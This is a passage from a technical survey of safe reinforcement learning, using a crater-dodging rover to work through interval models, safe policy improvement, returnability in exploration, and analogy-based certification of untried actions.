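To find the largest closed set, the rover starts with all pairs that can't lead directly into a crater. It then removes every pair that might lead to a square with no remaining actions, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the lane between two rows of craters, every move might end in a crater, so the first step excludes all pairs inside the lane. This leaves the lane's squares with no actions, so the next round removes every pair that might lead into the lane. At the lane's western mouth, this rules out driving east, and also north and south, because a slip could carry the rover into the lane. Driving west remains, so the mouth is still usable.

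Engelen and colleagues apply the same principle to rewards. They calculate a value on the assumption that the worst possible next state always occurs:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(s) = \max_a\ \min_{s'\text{ possible}}\ \big[R(s,a)+\gamma V_{\text{worst}}(s')\big].$$

This is a lower bound on the best achievable value, whatever the true probabilities are. If each step in a crater gives a reward of −1 and each step elsewhere gives 0, the squares with a worst-case value of 0 are exactly those in the largest closed set without craters.

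Counting can't show that an outcome is impossible. More drives without a slip to the south lower the rover's upper bound on the chance of such a slip but never bring it to zero, and even a small risk per step adds up over a long run. The rover therefore needs either the list of possible next states or an assumption that lets it learn the list from finite data, such as a minimum probability for every possible outcome.

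Interval models have the same difficulty. If an interval contains both zero and positive values, we can't tell from the data whether the transition exists. Schnitzer and colleagues note that this causes no trouble when computing the probability of reaching a crater, but it complicates requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Existing methods therefore often assume that the possible next states are known and replace a lower limit of 0 with a small positive number. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, study such requirements, for example "return to base again and again and never enter a crater". They show that the classical verification methods extend to interval models, but with a sharp distinction that depends on the structure of the intervals.

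### Why local inference helps

A rover that estimates transition probabilities by counting outcomes has to assume the worst about every state-action pair it hasn't tried, so a limit on worst-case risk keeps it from trying the pairs it needs data on.

Local inference solves this problem because practice at safe pairs also narrows the widths at dangerous ones. If all soil behaves alike, practice on open soil is enough for the rover to reject driving east along the northern rim of a crater.

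More importantly, the rover can approve other moves before it first visits the rim. Suppose it has learned on open soil that driving north never leaves it south of where it started. Driving north from the rim is then safe, provided that the squares it can lead to also have safe actions. The rim square now has an action in the closed set, so the rover no longer has to rule out moves from the row above that might slip onto the rim. This adds several pairs to the closed set before the rover has been near the crater. Without local inference, the rim square would have no approved action, and the rover would have to rule out all of those moves.

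Local inference also reduces the number of lists of outcome probabilities to learn, from 400 to eight if the rover pools observations by ground type. This reduction matters more on longer drives. Under the simulation bound, a drive twice as long requires half the error, which takes four times as many observations for every list.

One list can provide information about another even if the two are not identical. In Schnitzer and colleagues' example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at a position is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known for every position. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at position A, 0.8 and 0.2 at B, and 0.2 and 0.8 at C. The probability at C is then twice the probability at A minus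 the probability at B. If we know from the data that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72 at A and between 0.73 and 0.77 at B, it must be between 0.59 and 0.71 at C, even if the rover has never been there.

All this depends on the assumed similarity, and a rim of ice that looks like soil would get the same approval.

### When pairs share their uncertainty

The worst-case calculation above assumed that the sets for different pairs are independent. Local inference makes the pairs dependent, because one unknown slip probability may apply to hundreds of them.

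Suppose the ground is tilted, so that a rover driving east slips north with probability $q$ and south with probability $0.2-q$. The data put $q$, which is the same everywhere, between 0.05 and 0.15. The rover's route has a crater just to its south and, later, another just to its north. If we take the worst case separately at each pair, the rover falls with probability 0.15 both times, and the total risk is $1-0.85^2$, or 28%. But the two slip probabilities must add up to 0.2, so if one is 0.15, the other is 0.05, and the true worst case is $1-0.85\times0.95$, or 19%. With a risk limit of 20%, the rover would reject the route under the first calculation and accept it under the second.

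The more accurate calculation is much harder in general. The worst $q$ for one square may be the best for another, so you can't choose the value from a backup at a single square. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the worst case over such linked sets is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in a reasonable time unless P = NP. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates their result, which applies even when the policy is fixed and the set of models is a convex polyhedron (a region bounded by flat faces).

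Grand-Clément gives a short proof that computing the worst case can be NP-hard. An agent moves between towns along one-way roads without making any decisions, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town. The set of models contains every way of assigning probabilities to the roads so that the probabilities out of each town add up to 1, and so do the probabilities into each town. The second condition links the probabilities of different towns. In the worst model, the agent stays away from home as long as possible. Its value reaches the lowest conceivable level only if it comes home after exactly as many steps as there are towns, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Computing the worst case therefore also determines whether such a round trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

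This result concerns the hardest cases. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the original proof needs many constraints across pairs, and studies sets with only one such constraint. With one unknown number, the rover can try many values. If it evaluates its policy at 101 evenly spaced values of $q$ from 0.05 to 0.15, every value in that range is within 0.0005 of one it tried, so the L1 error is at most 0.001. By the simulation bound, its estimate of the worst case for a 20-step drive is then off by at most 0.01. But with six unknown numbers, the same spacing requires about a trillion evaluations.

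Most methods therefore give up the links between pairs at the planning stage. Schnitzer and colleagues first use the shared parameters to narrow the range of possible values, as in the calculation for position C. They then give each pair its own set and take the worst case separately. The resulting set of models still contains every model they started with, so the guarantee remains valid but becomes more cautious. They compare three ways of doing this:

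- **A separate choice of parameters for each pair.** This is the most accurate of the three, but the agent has to solve a small optimisation problem for every pair in every round of planning.
- **An interval for each distinct formula.** The agent calculates the range of each transition probability once, and then plans with an ordinary interval model.
- **An interval for each parameter.** If there are fewer parameters than formulas, this takes fewer calculations in advance than an interval for each formula, but it ignores links between the parameters and can give wider intervals than the raw data do.

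The test included a Mars-rover problem with about 192,000 states and six parameters. From 100,000 simulated runs, the agent had to find limits on the success probability of the true best policy, with 99.9% confidence. The baseline pooled data only for transitions with identical formulas, and its limits were 0 and 0.797. With an interval for each formula, the limits were 0.488 and 0.515. This took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for the baseline, while the most accurate method had not finished after two hours. On the other problems, intervals for each formula often gave the same limits as the most accurate method. Most of the benefit of sharing data therefore seems to come from narrowing the intervals, and little of that benefit seems to be lost when planning treats the intervals as independent.

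The agent's data can also be used to test the shared structure. If no parameter values fit all the intervals at once, the assumed formulas are probably wrong, because this happens with probability at most $\delta$ when they are right. The test works only where the agent has data, so it wouldn't detect ice on a rim that the rover has never visited.

Separating the pairs can lower the guaranteed value much more when the agent could learn during the run. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with none. Both states lead back to the start, and the agent doesn't know which action is which. If we take the worst case separately for each action, both lead to the state without a reward and the value is 0. If we instead require that exactly one action leads to the reward, then for $\gamma = 0.95$ the value is 4.9 when the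 agent chooses at random every time, and 9.3 when it chooses at random once and then sticks to whichever action the first outcome shows to be right.

### Improving a policy from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from records can't try actions to test its model, so it has to decide which parts of the model to trust. In Laroche and Trichelair's safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the agent trusts the estimate for a state-action pair if the records contain at least $m$ tries of that pair. For all other pairs, the new policy must choose the action with the same probability as the old policy.

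Suppose the old policy drove east from some square 7,000 times, north 2,990 times and south 10 times, and never west. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy keeps driving south in 0.1% of cases and still never drives west. It shifts the remaining 99.9% to whichever of east and north has the higher value in the estimated model.

Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, give the threshold for an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ as

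$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is then worse than the old one by at most $4\varepsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value. For the rover with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the threshold is 15,661 visits per pair. The bound on the loss, before subtracting the predicted improvement, is 160, although no policy can earn more than 20. Lowering that bound to 1 takes about 400 million visits per pair.

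*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives tighter bounds by rewriting the problem so that each step has only two possible outcomes. The threshold then grows only logarithmically with the number of states. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues still called the resulting bound the best known. It reduces the rover's requirement to about 67 million visits, a sixth of the original but still impractical.

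In practice, researchers choose a threshold and then calculate the permitted loss. With a threshold of 200, the tighter bound permits a loss of more than 500 for the rover. The permitted loss was 2,895 on a simulated taxi problem in Engelen and colleagues' experiments, which used the same threshold. Good results at such thresholds are evidence that the method works on those problems, but the guarantee doesn't ensure them.

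*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) does without a threshold. It chooses the policy whose advantage over the old one is largest in the worst model:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M}\ \big[V^{\pi}_M(s_0)-V^{\pi_{\text{old}}}_M(s_0)\big].$$

The old policy has an advantage of 0 over itself, so the maximum can't be negative. So if the set of models contains the true one, the new policy is at least as good as the old. The comparison uses the same model for both policies, so much of the uncertainty they share cancels. For example, if both begin by crossing the same stretch of sand, uncertainty about the sand affects them equally. Simão and Spaan note that SPIBB is easier to compute because it plans only in the estimated model.

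Plain SPIBB can't introduce an action that the old policy never took in a given state. Simão and Spaan remove this restriction for states that consist of several variables, or factors. Their example is a temperature controller for three rooms in a row. The first room's next temperature depends only on the first two rooms, so the controller can pool observations across all temperatures of the third. If it has enough data on each room separately, it can choose an action that it has never tried at the current combination of temperatures.

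The threshold also falls, because it depends on the number of values each factor can take instead of the number of states. Say each of the three rooms has ten temperature levels, a heater is either on or off, and the middle room's next temperature depends on the temperatures of all three rooms. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, plain SPIBB needs about 141,000 observations for each of 2,000 state-action pairs. The factored version needs about 32,000 for each factor and each combination of the values it depends on. In Simão and Spaan's experiments, the factored version needed up to ten times fewer samples than plain SPIBB. The user has to know in advance which factors depend on which.

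Engelen and colleagues pooled the counts of all pairs whose transition probabilities follow the same formulas, which improved data efficiency by more than two orders of magnitude on a grid world and a rock-paper-scissors game. On the taxi problem and a version of Pac-Man, they achieved a similar improvement by removing, without using any data, every action whose best-case value was lower than $V_{\text{worst}}$ for the same state. Such an action can't be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

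For a rover near craters, pooling removes a protection that plain SPIBB provides by accident. If the old policy never drove along a rim, plain SPIBB keeps the new one from doing so too. With pooled counts, thousands of drives on open soil make driving along the rim a known pair, and the new policy may do it if the shortcut earns enough reward to outweigh a 10% chance of falling. The operators therefore need a separate limit on the risk of falling.

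Pooling also means that one bad estimate affects many pairs. On three of Engelen and colleagues' five benchmarks, some datasets produced a policy worse than the old one, and the losses were larger with pooled counts. In the rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these losses and kept the gain in data efficiency.

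## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that collects its own data must be able to keep exploring after every move. If a rover drives down a slope it can't climb back up, it is undamaged, but from then on it can learn only about the ground at the bottom. Safe exploration therefore depends on *returnability*, the existence of a safe way back to states already known to be safe.

### Why the usual guarantees fail

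Most guarantees for exploration assume that the Markov decision process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so an algorithm such as R-MAX can send it toward the states it has the least data on. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practical problems.

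Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, but it doesn't solve the problem. It requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as the best policy in every environment of a given class. Suppose a crater might contain a reward larger than anything on the plain. An agent that never enters is never optimal if the reward is there, but an agent that enters is stuck if it isn't. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. Like PAC-MDP, asymptotic optimality counts every action in a trap as optimal.

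*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) calls such results bleak for safe exploration. It contrasts asymptotically optimal agents with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior beliefs. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, which the paper describes as reasonable. An agent that explores safely likewise risks never finding the best policy.

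### A way home with probability δ

Moldovan and Abbeel describe the agent's uncertainty by a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over transition models. The agent leaves a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$. It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy for which

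$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T\big)\Big]\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where $P$ is a model drawn from the belief. Here $\delta$ is the required chance of getting home, not an error rate.

Informally, a policy is $\delta$-safe if the agent can get home with probability $\delta$ whenever the recall comes. The formula is weaker because it averages over recall times. Moldovan and Abbeel let the recall come with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the chance that it hasn't come within the first hundred steps is 0.6%, so a policy that is certain to drive the rover into a crater just after step 100 can still be 0.99-safe. Their method also allows a fixed recall time.

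Other definitions of return are stricter. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a state passes the basic test if some action has a positive chance of reaching the known safe set and no chance of leaving the states that are immediately safe. The agent may need many attempts, but the expected time to return is finite. Because a slip can still leave the agent somewhere safe with no way back, the method also requires a return path that withstands such slips. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) instead accepts a small risk by selecting only trajectories that allow a reset with probability at least $1-\xi$.

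### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counter-example to each of three simpler definitions of safety. One defines safety by a list of safe states or state-action pairs. It fails because a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same state-action pair, as in the example in the first section.

The definition also requires a single return policy for all models, because a way home can exist in every possible world without the rover knowing which way it is. Suppose the rover can enter a basin that has an eastern and a western exit, one of which leads into a crater. The rover considers both arrangements equally likely and can't tell them apart from inside. It knows that a safe exit exists, but whichever exit it chooses, it gets home with probability 0.5.

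The remaining option is to check safety in the average model. Suppose a rover's only way home is up a ramp. With probability 0.8 the ramp is firm and every attempt to climb it succeeds. Otherwise it is too soft and every attempt fails. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home. Its real chance is only 0.8, because trying again doesn't change the ramp.

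### Replacing the belief with one corrected model

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses with three alternatives each. They place one row of gates per clause between the agent and its home. Each gate in a row stands for one alternative and opens only if that alternative is true, and one variable can control gates in many rows. The agent considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment opens a gate in every row and therefore satisfies every clause. The problem is hard because gates in different rows can depend on the same variable, just as worst-case evaluation is hard when pairs share their uncertainty.

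The algorithm therefore calculates a lower bound on the chance of return. It uses the average model $\bar P$ but adds a correction to each pair:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

The correction, which is never positive, is needed because the average model does not capture any link between the probability of reaching $s'$ and the chance of getting home from $s'$. Both may depend on the same unknown facts. In the worst case, the chance of getting home is 1 in the models where $s'$ is less likely than average and 0 in the models where $s'$ is more likely. The formula corrects for this worst case at every step.

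The algorithm then plans in two steps:

1. **The return policy.** It finds the policy with the highest corrected chance $v(s)$ of getting home from each state. At home $v = 1$, and elsewhere $v(s) = \max_a\,[\sigma(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')]$.
2. **The outbound policy.** It maximises an ordinary exploration bonus, such as R-MAX's, subject to the constraint
$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar P,\pi_o}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)\,v(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

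Linear programming solves both steps efficiently. If the second step gives a policy that chooses at random between several actions, the agent takes the safest of them.

For the ramp, the correction is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per attempt. The bound satisfies $v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v$, so $v = 0.6$. This is below the true value of 0.8, so the rover is cautious. Halving the correction would make the bound exactly 0.8, which agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's observation that the correction is twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds.

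After each move, the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. The guarantee therefore covers only one plan at a time. Each new plan may carry a risk of up to $1-\delta$, so the total risk can build up over a long run.

### Experiments on grids and Martian terrain

In the grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one test, moving east would cut off the way back if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five, so the true chance of return was 0.8. The algorithm did not move east with $\delta = 1$ but did with $\delta$ at or below 0.6, as the calculation for the ramp predicts.

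Moldovan and Abbeel also generated random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, with 20% to 60% of them inaccessible. The safe explorer uncovered more of the map than the same explorer without the safety constraint, which kept dropping into places it couldn't leave.

The Martian test used satellite height data for an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It ran for 15,000 steps at each safety level. The table gives the information gained, measured as the reduction in the entropy of the height map.

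| Required chance of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even with the most cautious setting, it gained more than twice as much information as it did without a constraint. Checking a constraint of 0.98 in the average model, without the correction, worked as badly as having no constraint.

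These results show that returnability can help exploration as well as protect the rover. They provide less evidence about learning transition probabilities, because each move in these simulations has only one possible result once the heights are known. The rover learned about the terrain by looking at it and never had to estimate how often it slips.

### Why beliefs about different states have to be linked

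Moldovan and Abbeel allow beliefs in which the transition probabilities of different states are correlated, and say that safe exploration usually requires this. Suppose the rover assigns probability 0.9 to being able to climb sand slopes and requires a 0.98 chance of return. It won't drive down a sand slope if that slope is the only way back. But one sand slope near its starting point has a second way up, over firm soil, so the rover drives down it and tries to climb back over the sand.

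If the rover believes all sand slopes are alike, one successful climb raises its probability of being able to climb back up any other slope to 1, and it can use them all. If it instead holds a separate belief about each slope, the probability for the others stays at 0.9 however often it climbs this one, and it never drives down them. Correlated beliefs are a form of local inference. In the grid world, the height of a square links the agent's beliefs about different moves, because it affects moves into the square from every side and the agent sees it before making any of them.

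The agent uses the links when it updates its belief but not when it plans, because the average model and the correction depend only on the belief about each pair separately. The guarantee holds only under the belief, so it may fail if sand slopes are not alike.

### E4: an escape policy for unknown states

Some methods guarantee safety during learning even though they estimate each state-action pair's transitions only from visits to that pair. These methods need another source of knowledge about pairs the agent hasn't tried.

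*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) adds an escape policy to E3. The algorithm, E4, has a budget for expected discounted cost. When the agent enters an unknown state, it tries the actions it has taken least often there, as in E3. Before each move, it calculates the worst-case cost of escaping to known states afterwards, over all the models it considers possible, and counts every step in unknown states at the maximum cost. If the total comes within one step's maximum cost of the budget for unknown states, the agent stops experimenting and escapes. It then spends a fixed number of steps at low cost in known states before exploring again.

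In one example, the budget leaves 21 steps for a visit to unknown states. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps on average, so it can experiment for 18 steps and keep three for leaving the unknown states.

Here the agent relies on prior knowledge instead of local inference. It must know that the diameter is small enough for it to escape within the budget, which rules out craters. It also needs a set of possible models for the unknown states that includes the true one but is narrow enough for planning. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that visit counts can't provide such a set for states with few or no visits, and suggest using prior beliefs or an expert's models instead.

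In Bossens and Bishop's 10 by 10 grid, for example, the expert knows how moves work away from the walls, that moves fail at most 10% of the time, and that opposite walls are at least five steps apart. They call the method "local inference", but the expert supplies the models, and the agent only works out which might apply where it is. The example also falls outside their theorem, because it allows five steps in unknown states, while crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least 18.

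E4 keeps expected cost within the budget throughout learning, with high probability. That guarantee suits harms such as wear or minor collisions. Bossens and Bishop say that exceeding the budget on a single run is "dangerous but usually not catastrophic" in their setting, and that a different algorithm would be needed if one failure were fatal. E4 also needs an enormous amount of data. With their constants and $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a state on the rover's grid becomes known after about $3 \times 10^{25}$ visits.

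### RECREG: checking each action against a recovery policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability of ever failing, which is the kind of guarantee a rover near craters needs. The agent learns a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy only to avoid failure. When the task policy proposes an action, the agent estimates the risk of taking it and following the recovery policy afterward. If the risk at step $t$ is below a limit $\varepsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action. Failure can also depend on history. For example, a submarine may be required to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

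The limits $\varepsilon_t$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem states that the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$ if the checks are correct and the recovery policy's own risk from the start is below $\varepsilon$. Their proof treats runs that use only the recovery policy separately from the rest, but a single run can incur both the recovery policy's risk and the task policy's. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the rover starts on a rim, where the recovery policy has a 9% risk of falling on its first move and none afterwards. If the rover survives, the task policy can still take the risk allowed by the later limits. With the sequence the paper suggests, these limits add up to almost 4%, so the total risk can reach about 12.5%. The argument supports a bound of $\varepsilon$ plus the recovery policy's initial risk, which is enough if the rover starts somewhere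 safe.

The checks are the harder part. RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they carry them out:

- **Exact.** The agent knows all transition probabilities in advance, and the guarantee applies from the first step.
- **Model-based.** The agent estimates the probabilities from visit counts and calculates the risk in the estimated model.
- **Model-free.** The agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. The guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

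The model-based mode relies on sufficient visits to every state-action pair instead of local inference. The proof also assumes a finite detection horizon $H^*$, meaning that if an action's eventual risk reaches the limit, its risk within $H^*$ steps must also reach it. Suppose the rover spreads a 10% risk evenly over a 20-step drive, so that each $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.005, and $H^*$ is 20. The L1 error must then be below 0.0005 at every pair. By the width formula for counts, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ per pair, this requires more than 665 million visits to each pair, including the one where the rover drives south from a crater's rim.

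The guarantee therefore applies only after the agent has done the dangerous part of its learning. The convergence proof allows for a check that "may be wrong at first". In the tabular experiments, both learning modes reached the required safety level in almost all cases, but the reported figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes. They show how safe the policy is after learning, but a rover on a planet would also have to survive the earlier episodes.

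### Seeing danger or asking about it

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an agent can tell which states within a certain number of steps are unsafe, even if it doesn't know what its actions will do. The agent starts with a prior belief about the transition probabilities of each state-action pair and updates it by counting observed transitions. It uses this belief to estimate the mean and variance of the risk over the next few steps, and then how confident it can be that the risk is below a given level. The estimates of the mean and variance are approximate, so the bound on short-term risk is too.

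The rover can't learn from sight alone that driving south from a rim leads into the crater. If it starts with a uniform prior over all 100 squares, it estimates that risk at 1%, and the method's formula gives about 99% confidence that the risk is below 10%, when the true risk is 80%. The rover can't safely learn about this risk by trying the move, so the prior has to contain that knowledge.

The agent can also ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), it consults a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. This is the same local inference used for transition probabilities, applied to advice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) makes the assumption precise by requiring that using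 the mentor's action for another state reduces safety by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. If $L$ is 0.02 per square, advice from three squares away adds at most six percentage points to the risk of catastrophe on that step. The 2025 paper reports that, without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in ordinary settings.

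## Analogous Safe-state Exploration: certifying dangerous places from safe practice

In Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), the agent practises where it is known to be safe and uses what it learns to identify safe actions elsewhere before first taking them. It does this without asking a mentor for help. With high probability, it never takes an unsafe action.

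The paper uses the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Before such a walk, a tightrope walker would first want to practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. If a given step from a given position moves the walker in the same way on both ropes, practice on the low rope provides all the data needed for the high one.

### Analogies between state-action pairs

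ASE's agent receives two functions that describe which pairs are alike. The first, $\alpha$, matches up next states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$, then $\alpha(s,a,s',\tilde s,\tilde a)$ is the state where the equivalent outcome would have put it after action $\tilde a$ in state $\tilde s$. The second, $\Delta$, is a similarity measure. It bounds how much the probabilities of matched outcomes differ:

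$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s'\mid s,a)-T\big(\alpha(s,a,s',\tilde s,\tilde a)\mid \tilde s,\tilde a\big)\big|\;\le\;\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big).$$

For the tightrope, a state consists of a rope and a position on it. The function $\alpha$ matches position $x'$ on the practice rope with position $x'$ on the real one, and $\Delta$ is 0 if the ropes behave identically.

For the rover, $\alpha$ might match the crater south of a rim square with the ordinary square south of a practice square. If driving east from the rim square leads east, south and north with probabilities 0.79, 0.11 and 0.10, and the probabilities from the practice square are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then $\Delta$ must be at least 0.02. Analogies can also connect different actions. On level ground, driving north is like driving east with the outcomes rotated by 90 degrees, so practice in one direction can be used for all four.

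Ground types are a special case, with $\Delta = 0$ within a type. Roderick and colleagues chose not to group states this way because some similarities don't divide the states into groups. If similarity decreases with distance, each square in a row may be like its neighbour even though the first and last squares have little in common.

### The width at a pair the agent has never tried

Suppose the agent has tried $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ often and $(s,a)$ never. It copies the observed frequencies from $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, using $\alpha$ to match the outcomes. The error of this estimate has two sources: the frequencies may be off by up to the confidence width $\hat\varepsilon(\tilde s,\tilde a)$, and the two pairs may differ by up to $\Delta$. By the triangle inequality, the width at the untried pair is

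$$\varepsilon^{\Delta}(s,a)=\min_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)}\big[\hat\varepsilon(\tilde s,\tilde a)+\Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)\big].$$

If the agent's own data on $(s,a)$ give a smaller width, it uses those instead.

Algorithm 6 in the paper's appendix doesn't quite do this. It picks the analogue with the smallest sum but stores only the analogue's own width, leaving out $\Delta$. Suppose the rover has a width of 0.04 on soil and has never driven on sand, and $\Delta$ between soil and sand is 0.4. If soil is the best analogue available, Algorithm 6 would give sand a width of 0.04, and the rover would treat sand as if it were soil, which could be unsafe. With $\Delta$ included, the width is 0.44 and sand remains unknown. The omission looks like an error in the write-up, since the paper's argument uses the triangle inequality, but anyone implementing the algorithm from the appendix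 should add the missing term.

ASE bases its estimate on a single analogue rather than pooling several. A rover that practises driving east has to return to the same square before each try, because what it observes elsewhere doesn't add to that square's count. If all soil is alike, pooling by ground type would use every eastward move on soil.

### The minimum transition probability

To keep the agent in a closed set, ASE must determine which next states are possible, and it can't do this from transition counts alone. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every transition probability is either 0 or at least $\tau$, a positive number known to the agent.

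For the rover, $\tau = 0.1$, so each next square has a true probability of either 0 or at least 0.1. If the width at a pair is below $\tau/2 = 0.05$, the estimate is below 0.05 for squares the move can't lead to and above 0.05 for squares it can. The rover can then tell exactly which squares are possible, even for a pair it has never tried.

ASE looks for analogues with $\Delta$ below $\tau/4$. At that limit, $\Delta = 0.025$, which leaves 0.025 for the analogue's own width. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and five possible outcomes known in advance, the width formula for counts gives

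$$n=\frac{2\,(3.40+13.82)}{0.025^2}\approx 55{,}000$$

visits to the analogue. If the rover doesn't know which squares a move can reach, the number is about 266,000. With a perfect analogue ($\Delta = 0$) and known outcomes, it falls to about 13,800. At $\Delta = 0.05$ no amount of practice would be enough.

These numbers are high because an L1 width limits the error in every probability in the list, but the rover only needs to know which ones are zero. If a next square has a probability of at least $p$, the chance that it fails to appear in $n$ tries is at most $(1-p)^n$. This chance is at most $\delta$ when $n \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses this requirement to make sure that an agent misses no transition. For the rover, with $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it gives 132 tries for a single next square. A move can have at most ten possible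 next squares if each has a probability of at least 0.1, and 153 tries are enough to see all of them with probability at least $1 - 10^{-6}$.

The same 153 tries would also show which outcomes are possible at an untried pair. If $\Delta$ is below $\tau$, an outcome can't have probability 0 at one pair and 0.1 or more at the other, so both pairs have the same possible outcomes. ASE could therefore certify the rover's moves with about 1/360 of the practice, and could use analogues up to four times as different. The reduction in practice is larger for smaller $\tau$, because the number of tries grows with $1/\tau^2$ under the L1 requirement and roughly with $1/\tau$ under the direct test. The rover would still need accurate probabilities to find a near-optimal policy, but it could collect that data after learning where it was safe to drive.

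*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a bound between these two. With $\frac{32}{p}\ln\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\eta}$ samples per pair, there is a probability of $1-\eta$ that, for every pair, all possible next states appear and each estimated probability is at least three quarters of the true one. For the rover with $\eta = 0.05$, this takes 4,350 samples per pair. A true slip probability of 0.1 would then be estimated as at least 0.075.

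### Is a known minimum probability realistic?

The assumption predates ASE. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces it to 2017 work by Daca and colleagues, and it is common in statistical model checking, which tests properties of a system by running it many times. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) repeats the argument that the assumption is relatively light and realistic in many settings. Questions about unlimited time require some information about the system, and one number is much less to ask for than a full list of possible transitions.

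That is convincing for a communication protocol whose designers chose the probabilities. It is less convincing for terrain, where a slip could have a probability of one in a thousand. Suppose the edge of the crater crumbles, so that a rover driving north from the rim slides back into the crater with probability 0.0125, but never slides on open ground. The L1 difference is only 0.025, so the analogy can be correct even though $\tau = 0.1$ is wrong. The rover would certify the move after practising on open ground, and after 55 moves from the rim it would have an even chance of having fallen into the crater. More practice on open ground wouldn't reveal the danger, because the ground there doesn't crumble.

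If the rare slip also happens on open ground, the larger number of visits provides some protection. If a slip has probability 0.01, the rover has about a 21% chance of never seeing one in 153 tries, but almost no chance of never seeing one in 55,000.

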